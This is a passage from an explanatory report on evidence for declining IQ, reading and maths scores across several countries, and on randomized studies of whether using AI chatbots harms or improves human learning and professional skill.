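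Lower effort seems a less likely explanation. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) cites a Danish study in which less motivated men generally scored higher than more motivated ones, perhaps because some able students were the least keen to serve. The finding doesn't rule out a fall in everyone's effort over time, but it makes poor motivation an unconvincing explanation for low scores on this test.

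An earlier study of Danes tested between 2006 and 2019 attributed most of the decline to the switch to computers and to changes in who took the test. Neither genetic selection nor migration seemed to have contributed.

### German pupils

*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,474 pupils aged about 15 from representative samples collected for the PISA school tests. The pupils had 14 minutes to answer 16 questions, each of which showed three geometric figures and asked for the next two in the sequence. This tests figural reasoning, a part of fluid ability.

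Scores fell by 0.34 to 0.38 standard deviations between 2012 and 2022, or 5.1 to 5.7 IQ points. Oberleiter and colleagues put the fall at 4.7 to 5.2 points a decade because they count both end years and so divide by eleven years. Either way, scores fell faster than in Norway. The result is surprising because fluid ability made some of the largest gains in the twentieth century.

Most of the fall, about 4 to 5 points, came between 2012 and 2018. The 2012 pupils used paper, while the later groups used computers. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that the new format doesn't explain the fall because the test passed a check for measurement invariance. That check can detect whether some questions became harder relative to others. But if the computer made every question harder by the same amount, the results would look just like a fall in ability. A general drop in effort would look the same, and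 pupils had little reason to try hard on a test that did not count towards their grades.

The format problem doesn't affect the comparison between 2018 and 2022, because both groups used computers, but scores fell by only about 1 point between those years. The study is therefore good evidence that scores fell, but only suggestive evidence that figural reasoning declined.

One explanation for the changing pattern of scores in Austria is specialisation, but this doesn't fit the German result well, because people who specialise should improve at some tasks without getting worse at others. Oberleiter and colleagues suggest instead that phones and computers left pupils with less time for map-reading, puzzles and drawing, though they did not test this.

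### Conflicting results in the United States

American IQ scores may still be rising, though more slowly. The evidence comes from the WAIS-5, the 2024 edition of the Wechsler test for adults. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) examined results from 186 people aged 16 to 90 who took both this edition and the previous one, the WAIS-IV. The publisher varied which test came first so that practice would not favour either one. Another 98 people, all aged 16, took the WAIS-5 and a children's test from 2014.

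Both comparisons implied a gain of 1.2 points a decade, well below the usual 3. The older edition's norms date from 2007–08, about 15 years before the new ones. At the usual rate, people should have scored about 4.5 points higher on the older edition than on the new one, but at 1.2 points a decade the difference is only about 1.8 points.

Winter and colleagues list the small samples as a limitation. In the larger comparison, though, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.92, so each person's two results were usually close. By a rough calculation, with 186 people, chance would rarely change the average difference by more than a point, which is too little to explain the gap between 4.5 points and 1.8. Differences between the two norm groups add further uncertainty. The result has legal consequences because American guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability recommend subtracting 0.3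 points for each year since a test's norms were collected. If scores now rise by only 1.2 points a decade, that correction is too large for recent tests.

ScienceAlert describes a study by Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues of 394,378 American adults who volunteered to take a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Overall scores fell, as did scores on abstract patterns and on sequences of letters and numbers. Verbal reasoning scores changed too little to meet the researchers' threshold for a meaningful fall. Scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional objects rose. The overall decline was steepest among people aged 18 to 22 and those with less education.

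The volunteers chose to take the test, so their average can change even if nobody's ability does. Suppose half the visitors to a site are puzzle enthusiasts who average 110 and the rest average 100. If enthusiasts later make up only a fifth of visitors, the overall average falls from 105 to 102. Dworak and colleagues found declines within age groups, education levels and both sexes, so a simple shift in these characteristics can't explain the result. A general loss of able volunteers would also have lowered the rotation scores, unless the newer volunteers were especially good at spatial tasks. Self-selection is still a serious problem, but it doesn't easily explain the whole pattern.

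Other American results also vary. A 2018 review by Flynn and Michael Shayer, cited by Reason, found that scores kept rising at about 3 points a decade between 1989 and 2014. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 adolescents in which fluid reasoning rose by 2.3 points a decade at age 13 but fell by 1.7 at age 18. It rose by 3.5 points among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. A national average can therefore hide gains in one group and losses in another.

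### Countries where scores still rise

Winter and colleagues cite research suggesting that IQ scores are falling in richer countries and rising in less developed ones, which would narrow the gap between them. They also cite a separate meta-analysis that found an average gain of 0.22 points a year, with the clearest gains in middle-income countries and younger generations.

National wealth doesn't reliably predict whether scores rise or fall, however. In Austria, a rich country, scores rose on every subtest between 2005 and 2024, according to *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold*. Hegelund and colleagues cite a synthesis that found declines in 13 countries, including some in Africa. Most evidence from poorer countries comes from scattered samples, so it can't show a turning point as clearly as sixty years of conscript scores can.

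Better nutrition and longer schooling could explain why the gains slowed first in rich countries. Danish men born in 1980 were on average 5 centimetres taller than those born in 1940, and their median schooling rose from 9 years to 11. Height, schooling and family size together accounted for 99.6% of the variation in average scores between those birth years. This close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that rose steadily over the same period would fit well. Among individual men, height correlated only modestly with test scores (0.26), and number of siblings hardly at all (−0.06).

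If these improvements did raise scores, further gains should shrink once most people are well fed and finish school. This could explain why scores stopped rising, but not why they fell. Scores would fall only if something got worse or the test became less suitable for the people taking it.

### Which parts of the Norwegian test changed?

The Norwegian test has three parts: arithmetic, word meanings and figure matrices similar to Raven's. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) looked at each part separately to see whether a change in general ability could explain the trend in total scores.

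They found that the rise until 1993 came mostly from the matrices, while the later fall came from arithmetic and word meanings. The turning point matches the one in the study of brothers, because men born in 1975 reached testing age around 1993. RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a commentary posted on a test company's forum, adds that arithmetic scores are now lower than in 1957, while matrices scores have been steady for about a generation.

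Nordmo and colleagues then used statistical models to separate changes in general ability from changes specific to each part of the test. A fall in general ability should have lowered scores on all three parts in proportion to their *g*-loadings, but the changes were too uneven to fit that pattern. The researchers attributed the falls in arithmetic and word meanings to those specific abilities and to changes in how the test worked. They found that the earlier gains were not a uniform rise in general ability either.

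One likely reason is that words every 19-year-old knew in the 1950s may be rare today, so a young man can miss their meaning even if he knows as many words as his grandfather did. The fall in arithmetic scores is harder to dismiss. According to RiotIQ, Nordmo and colleagues link it to Norwegian schools now spending less time on calculation by hand and more on mathematical concepts. That would be a real loss of one skill, though students may have gained another that the test doesn't measure.

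The comparison with 1957 is not exact. Nordmo and colleagues describe the test as unchanged, but Wahlkrantz and Melin note that the armed forces modernised the arithmetic questions in the mid-1960s and made them multiple-choice in the 1990s. The multiple-choice format allowed guessing, which should have raised scores, so the later fall is more striking. But the modernised questions may have been harder. The group taking the test also changed after 2008, when the armed forces began screening out some men beforehand and testing women.

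Fluid ability may have kept improving even though matrices scores held steady. Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024) found in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* that the test measures high ability imprecisely. If many people already answer nearly every question correctly, further gains in ability will barely raise the average score.

These findings also limit what the comparison of brothers can prove. A younger brother grows up with slightly newer vocabulary and slightly different mathematics lessons, so an ageing test would lower his score just as a real loss of ability would. Bratsberg and Rogeberg's design is good at ruling out differences between families, but it can't distinguish an ageing test from a real loss of ability.

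### Scores, skills or *g*?

Most of these studies support a fall in test scores, and some support a fall in particular skills. None establishes a fall in *g*.

| Evidence | Have scores fallen? | Have particular skills declined? | Has *g* declined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian conscripts | Yes, since the 1975 birth year | Probably arithmetic; vocabulary is uncertain because the words are old | The part-by-part analysis counts against it |
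| Danish conscripts | Yes, by a small and uncertain amount | Not shown by the total score | Not shown |
| German pupils | Yes, by 5 to 6 points | Possibly figural reasoning | One type of question can't settle this |
| American online volunteers | Yes, among those who took part | Possibly abstract reasoning; spatial rotation improved | Not shown |
| WAIS-5 | No, they rose slowly | Not tested | Not tested |

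The Norwegian analysis doesn't prove that general ability held steady. Wahlkrantz and Melin point out that ability can really decline while a test also stops working as it once did. They also found little published evidence on how well the Nordic tests now measure ability, partly because the armed forces keep the questions secret. Publishing results for individual questions would help show how much of the fall in vocabulary scores comes from outdated words, and need not reveal what the questions are.

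## Are reading, mathematics and adult skills declining?

Norwegian conscripts' scores fell mainly in arithmetic and vocabulary, which are closer to what schools teach than abstract puzzles are. International surveys test such skills directly and, unlike most conscript tests, cover both sexes. They show that teenagers' reading and mathematics scores have declined in most rich countries and that adult literacy has rarely improved.

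### How skills tests differ from IQ tests

The largest of these surveys is PISA, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs every few years in reading, mathematics and science. Pupils have to apply what they have learned, for example to decide whether a graph supports a claim. IQ tests also include some taught skills, but their designers usually try to make scores depend less on particular lessons. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* stresses that PISA scores reflect everything pupils have learned up to the age of 15, so a fall can have causes that go back ten years or more.

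PISA tests a sample of pupils in each country, which Cormann (2026), the head of the OECD, compares to an opinion poll. In 2025, about 760,000 pupils represented some 33 million in 91 countries and economies. Chalkbeat, an American education news site, reports that too few schools responded in the United States for the OECD to rule out bias in the country's results, or to say whether any bias would raise or lower them.

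PISA reuses some questions so that results from different years can be compared. Suppose pupils in 2015 got 60% of the repeated questions right and pupils in 2025 got 55%. The questions are the same, so the difference comes from the pupils or the conditions in which they took the test. Statisticians can then place new questions on the old scale by checking how the same pupils did on the new and repeated questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index links AI models and benchmarks in much the same way. PISA also doesn't reset its average as IQ tests do, so a fall is visible in the published scores.

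### The 2025 results

The OECD published the latest results in September 2026. The averages for reading, mathematics and science were all the lowest so far, although science was not clearly below its 2022 level.

| Subject | OECD average in 2025 | Change since 2022 | Change since 2015 | Change since 2015 outside the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 461 | −14 | −28 | −16 |
| Mathematics | 463 | −9 | −22 | −8 |
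| Science | 482 | −3 (could be chance) | −7 | About level |

The three subjects began to fall at different times. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, reading peaked around 2012, while mathematics stayed close to its 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026) gives a reading score of 501 in 2012 and 466 in 2025. This series probably covers only the OECD countries with results for the whole period, which would explain why it ends slightly above the 461 in the table.

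The share of pupils in OECD countries who fall below the basic level in all three subjects rose from 16% in 2022 to 20% in 2025. These pupils have trouble with tasks such as understanding a simple text or working out which product in a shop is better value.

The decline is widespread but not universal. Between 2015 and 2025, reading scores fell by 64 points a decade in Iceland and 61 in Slovenia, but rose by 34 a decade in Türkiye. Eight countries and economies improved in all three subjects between 2022 and 2025. The United Kingdom gained 12 points in science over the same period and held steady in reading and mathematics. Many of the other countries that improved, such as Cambodia, Jordan and the Philippines, started from low scores and may be catching up as more children get effective schooling.

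Reading scores in OECD countries fell most among pupils from well-off families. Between 2022 and 2025, the most advantaged quarter of pupils dropped 20 points and the most disadvantaged quarter dropped 4. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest scorers widened slightly. Both can happen because family background is only loosely related to test scores. It accounts for about 12% of the variation in science scores, so many advantaged pupils do badly. If weak readers from well-off homes fell furthest, the gap between rich and poor pupils would shrink while the gap between strong and weak readers grew.

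More pupils now also read fast and inaccurately. The reading test opens with simple statements that measure how quickly and accurately pupils process a sentence. The share who answered these fast but wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. (The OECD's headline figure for hasty reading, apparently a different measure, nearly doubled to 9%.) The increase in rushing is too small to explain much of the decline by itself. If an extra 5% of pupils rushed and each lost 100 points as a result, the average reading score would fall by 5 points, but it fell by 25 between 2018 and 2025. Rushing could explain more of the decline if many other pupils rush on some questions.

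### The reading fall on an IQ-type scale

In science, the top tenth of pupils in an average OECD country scored at least 258 PISA points more than the bottom tenth. In a bell-shaped distribution, that gap is about 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 101 points. If reading and mathematics scores are spread similarly, reading has fallen by 0.28 standard deviations since 2015. On a scale like that of IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, this equals 4.2 points, and the fall in mathematics equals 3.3. A pupil with an average reading score in 2025 would have outscored only about 39% of pupils in 2015.

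These numbers are close to the fall in Norwegian IQ scores, but they don't show that teenagers' IQs fell by four points. One reason is that PISA scores can change much faster than general intelligence plausibly could. Latvia's reading score fell by 45 points in three years, or nearly 7 points on the IQ-type scale. Changes in teaching, reading habits or willingness to work through a test could change scores that quickly.

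The falls also differ between subjects. Pupils who read well usually do well in science too, with a correlation of 0.87 within countries. If a loss of general ability had caused the whole decline in reading, science should have fallen almost as much, but it fell by only a quarter as much. Countries with larger falls in reading also tended to do worse in mathematics and science, so some shared influence affected all three subjects. It could be a change in general ability, but worse schooling or weaker concentration would produce the same pattern.

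The OECD also equates about 20 points with a year of schooling. By that measure, the fall in reading equals nearly a year and a half of learning. The conversion is rough, because estimates of what a 15-year-old gains in a year range from around 10 points in Serbia to 25 or more in parts of the United Kingdom.

### Literacy and numeracy among adults

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65. Its second cycle, in 2022 and 2023, covered about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies. Compared with the first cycle, about a decade earlier in most countries, average literacy clearly rose only in Finland and Denmark, and stayed level or fell everywhere else with comparable results. Average numeracy improved in several countries.

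Adults aged 25 to 34 generally scored higher than those aged 55 to 65 in both skills. But skills fade with age and older people had less schooling on average, so a single survey can't show whether younger generations are more able.

Graduates scored higher than people who had only finished secondary school, who scored higher than those who had left earlier. The share of adults with degrees has grown, so a stable overall average could mean that scores fell within education groups. For example, if graduates averaged 290 points and everyone else averaged 260, an increase in graduates from 30% to 40% of adults would raise the overall average from 269 to 272. If the average stayed at 269 instead, people with the same education would be scoring about 3 points lower. Ageing and immigration can also pull the average down, so lower scores within education groups don't necessarily mean that any individual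 has lost skill.

The adult results make it harder to blame schools alone for the decline among teenagers, since most of the adults had left school long before. But the two surveys cover different countries and use different questions, so they don't establish a common cause.

### The pandemic and school closures

The timing of the pandemic fits the fall in mathematics scores much better than the fall in reading scores. Mathematics scores fell by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022, whereas reading scores had been declining since about 2012. The largest drop in reading between two rounds came after 2022, when schools were open again.

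Differences between countries are also evidence against school closures being the main cause. Sweden did not close its schools in the spring of 2020, but its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks, and its score barely changed. Colombia's score fell by 9 points after a similar closure.

Some of the decline started in primary school. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) compares its results with those of PIRLS, a reading test that pupils mostly take at age 9 or 10. Most of the falls in PISA scores followed falls in PIRLS scores when the pupils were younger. Part of that evidence comes from children tested in 2016, well before the pandemic.

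The pandemic could have harmed pupils in ways other than school closures. The pupils of 2025 were 10 or 11 when it began, an age at which children usually go from learning to read to understanding harder texts. The share of children aged about ten who were absent at least once every two weeks also rose, from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. The pandemic probably worsened a decline that had already begun.

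### Screens and less reading

Changes in reading habits are consistent with a longer decline. Between 2009 and 2018, pupils came to enjoy reading less, and more of them said that they read only if they had to. They also read fewer books and newspapers and more chats and online news. Since 2018, pupils have had particular trouble with long texts in the PISA test, as one would expect if they had less practice reading them.

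The evidence on screens is less consistent. The share of pupils who spend more than an hour a day on social networks rose by almost six percentage points after 2022, but the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* finds that total time on digital devices fell slightly. Schools that ban or restrict phones report less distraction, but in most countries their pupils score no higher in science. Schools with bigger problems may be more likely to adopt bans, so this doesn't show that bans fail.

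Schleicher goes further and attributes the decline in reading mainly to weaker focus and attention, but the country results don't support this very well. Hasty reading rose by more than 10 percentage points in Kosovo, the Dominican Republic and Bulgaria. Bulgaria's reading score fell steeply, but scores in Kosovo and the Dominican Republic fell by fewer than 10 points a decade, far less than the average OECD decline.

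Interest in learning matches the decline in reading more closely. Countries where fewer pupils now call themselves curious about many things tended to have larger falls in reading after 2022, with a correlation of 0.54. Either decline could have contributed to the other, though, because pupils who find reading harder may lose interest in subjects that require it.

### Did pupils just try less?

Lower effort could explain the fall, as it could for the German pupils' reasoning scores. In most countries pupils did report making less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The OECD looked for signs of this in their answers, and the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* describes three checks:

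- PISA randomly assigns pupils to take reading in the first or second hour. They score more than 10 points lower in the second hour, but this gap has generally not widened since 2018. Reading fell even among pupils who took it first, and often by more.
- Some pupils met the same science questions at the start of the test and others met them at the end. Results were usually only slightly worse at the end, and countries where pupils tired more did not have larger declines.
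- Some pupils tick the same answer all the way down a questionnaire, even when the statements contradict each other. This was slightly less common in 2025 than in earlier rounds.

These checks are good evidence against growing tiredness or carelessness as the main cause. They are weaker evidence against a small drop in effort throughout the test. But a general loss of effort should have lowered science scores too, and they hardly changed after 2022. Reduced effort probably explains some of the fall in reading, where long texts require more patience, but not most of it.

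The OECD found that changes in the mix of pupils taking the test don't account for the overall decline. Across the OECD, pupils from immigrant families score an average of 43 points lower in science than other pupils. If the gap in reading is similar, a rise of 10 percentage points in their share would lower the average reading score by about 4 points, a small part of the 28 lost. The steep fall among advantaged pupils also suggests a cause that affects children in well-off homes.

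No single cause explains both the timing of the declines and the differences between countries. Less practice with long texts is the most convincing partial explanation for the decline in reading, but it doesn't explain why mathematics held steady until 2018. The pandemic and missed lessons also contributed to the decline in reading.

### Pupils who use chatbots

The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of pupils in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Pupils who use chatbots for particular school tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an essay, score about 20 points lower in science than those who don't. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports a larger gap for the heaviest users. After adjustment for family background, pupils who draft with AI daily or almost daily averaged 481, compared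 with 509 for those who never or almost never do.

Such a gap could appear even if chatbots had no effect on learning. Suppose half of pupils are strong and average 520, and the other half are weak and average 460. If 20% of the strong pupils and 60% of the weak ones draft essays with AI, the users will average 475 and the non-users 500, a 25-point gap that comes entirely from who chooses to use the tool. Adjusting for family background doesn't solve this, because pupils from similar homes can differ greatly in ability, and PISA has no earlier scores for the same pupils.

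The gap in scores also varies with what pupils use chatbots for and where they live. Those who use them weekly for general help with learning score about the same as those who never do. Pupils who regularly use them for drafting score 36 points lower in New Zealand but 24 points higher in Thailand. Frequent users whose schools teach them to check AI's answers do slightly better than non-users, but advantaged pupils get such lessons more often, so this result doesn't prove a benefit either.

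Chatbots can't have started the decline in reading, which began about ten years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They could still be harming some pupils' learning, and randomized experiments can test that more directly.

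## Does using AI weaken or strengthen human thinking?

In some randomized experiments, people who had used AI did worse without it afterwards than people who had never had it, while in others they did better. Much seems to depend on whether they used AI to get answers or to understand the material.

To find out whether AI changes people's thinking, researchers have to measure what people can do without it. A student might write a better essay with a chatbot but learn less from writing it, and become a weaker writer after years of relying on chatbots. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) warns that tools like ChatGPT can improve performance while disrupting the memory formation and independent problem-solving that lasting learning requires.

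Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task to a tool, such as writing down a phone number instead of memorising it. Offloading usually helps while the tool is available, but people may do worse without it because they never stored the information or practised the skill.

### When students lose access to AI

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a Turkish high school, where Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 students practising mathematics, as reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

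Practice grades rose by 48% with the ordinary version and by 127% with the hints. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, which would mean about 50 marks if the latter averaged 60. The hints largely prevented this harm, but Bastani and colleagues don't claim that the hints improved learning, despite the much higher practice grades. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

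*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. In three experiments with 1,222 American volunteers, one group solved problems with GPT-5 and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
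|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. After all exclusions, 97% of the AI group remained, compared with 74% of the group without AI. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

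The AI users skipped more questions, which accounts for roughly half of the gap in each experiment, so they may have lost motivation as much as ability. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, which made skipping easy. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels harder once people get used to instant answers. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

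### When AI users learn more

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the computer labs allowed AI and half banned it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI averaged 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. They still led by 3.9 points a week later, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

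The first test had only five questions, so a gain of 7.2 points is about a third of a question per student. About 70% of the students who could use AI did so. If the rest gained nothing, the users gained about 10 points on average. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, which may explain why they learned more.

An AI tutor has also done better than a good class. In a randomized trial in an undergraduate physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) reported that students learned more in less time and felt more engaged with the tutor than in an active-learning lesson, in which students work on problems instead of just listening. This is a demanding comparison because active learning is already good teaching. But the tutor was built for teaching, so the result doesn't show what students would learn from a chatbot that readily does their homework.

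Other recent results vary widely. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students did better on programming tasks with ChatGPT but remembered less, both immediately and 48 hours later. In a randomized experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people kept some of their gains from AI after losing access to it and showed no sign of harm. The researchers don't call these gains learning, because the follow-up came right after the task and didn't require people to apply the same skills to a new task.

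Averaging such studies doesn't settle the question. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming students and found an average gain of 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 points on an IQ-type scale, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. The results differed far more than chance would explain, possibly in part because students in some studies still had AI during the test.

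Reviews of AI teaching tools are more positive. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Supported Instruction on Student Learning in STEM* cites several that found clear gains in science and mathematics, but those reviews cover adaptive software and tutoring systems as well as chatbots. In simulated surgery, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* found that learners reached about the same level of skill with AI tutors as with human experts.

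### Brain activity during essay writing

A much-publicised MIT Media Lab study is weaker evidence than these trials. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, people who wrote with ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

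Lower brain activity while a chatbot does some of the work isn't surprising, and it doesn't show that the writer has lost any ability. It is more relevant that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that final session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) argues for a more conservative interpretation of the results. The recall problem is believable, because people remember little of text they didn't compose, but the ChatGPT study can't establish a lasting change in the brain.

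### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

The main evidence that AI can erode an existing professional skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done in the three months after.

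Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Differences between the two periods might explain the fall in adenoma detection, because the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so any loss of skill may have mainly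 affected the detection of less dangerous growths.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

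| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved with AI by more than chance would easily explain. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, a much larger fall, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because only the Polish one is adjusted for differences between patients, and the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

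Timing could also explain the difference, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may change how doctors look at the screen, and that the effect may fade once they stop using it. If so, the doctors would have picked up a temporary habit rather than lost skill.

The evidence that AI causes lasting skill loss among doctors is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

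### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players improved after AI surpassed them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen instead. If KataGo's move would have given a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move was 3 percentage points worse.

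Go players' decisions improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, then got clearly better. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, moves that created a new sequence were 0.61 points worse on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, because moves that created a new sequence had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

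Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of this improvement. Shin and colleagues found that about 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also responded better when their opponents departed from the program's preferred moves.

The study has no control group, but the sudden change after decades of little progress makes AI the most likely cause. Go players also had unusually good conditions for learning from AI, because they could study with a program but their careers depended on playing well in matches without one.

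### Why the results differ

People seem to keep or gain ability when AI makes them think and they continue to practise. Bastani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this, because they decided which students got solutions and which got hints. Microsoft sells AI products, but its *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) also warns that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking if they lack safeguards for learning.

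Evidence from people who chose how to use AI supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mostly asked AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for those who had never had access. People who had access but said they didn't use it had also worked unaided, yet they solved 89%. Some of the gaps must therefore come from differences between the people who chose each approach, even though the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

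Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of AI users as working with the chatbot and 9% as having it do the work. The second group's essays were better at first, but the advantage had disappeared a week later. If about half of the 211 students could use AI, only about seven people had it do the work.

The effect of using AI may also depend on what people already know. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. In another study, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test taken without AI. Experts can compare AI's work with their own judgement, but beginners who accept it may never develop that judgement.

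### Calculators and satellite navigation

Earlier tools also took over mental work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user still decides what to calculate. Satellite navigation chooses the whole route, so a driver who follows it gets little practice at finding the way. People can use a chatbot for one step of a problem, like a calculator, or for the whole problem, like satellite navigation. Chatbots can do a much wider range of tasks than either tool, so a heavy user could lose practice in many skills at once.

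Losing practice in one skill doesn't necessarily lower general ability. Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic got worse as schools spent less time on calculation by hand, but their scores on abstract puzzles held steady. Liu and colleagues argue that some skills are harder to do without because others depend on them, so a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. On this view, offloading such skills is riskier for children than for adults who have already learned the basics.

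Research on school computers also suggests that how students use a tool matters more than whether they have access to it. Contractor and Reyes cite reviews that found computers and internet access did not consistently raise achievement. Programs that adapted to a student's level and gave immediate feedback did better, especially in mathematics. A chatbot can give that kind of help, but it can also do the exercise for the student.

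### Change over several years

Chatbots came too late to have caused the IQ declines recorded before 2022. PISA links drafting with AI to lower scores but doesn't show that one caused the other. Evidence about whether chatbots gradually change how people think therefore has to come from students who have used them since 2022.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) analyzed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics program made by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, with problems that require working on an interactive graph. After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on the word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, but did not change detectably among fifth graders, the youngest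 group.

*PAUSE* reports that students spent less time on problems and also did worse on later supervised questions that tested what they remembered, which suggests that some had skipped the learning rather than learned faster. FutureEd cautions that the study is a working paper and hasn't been peer reviewed. Reading scores were also already falling, which could affect word problems more than graphs. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use is reducing what students learn in one subject, though it doesn't show a decline in general reasoning.

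## Which definitions of general intelligence allow people and machines to be compared?

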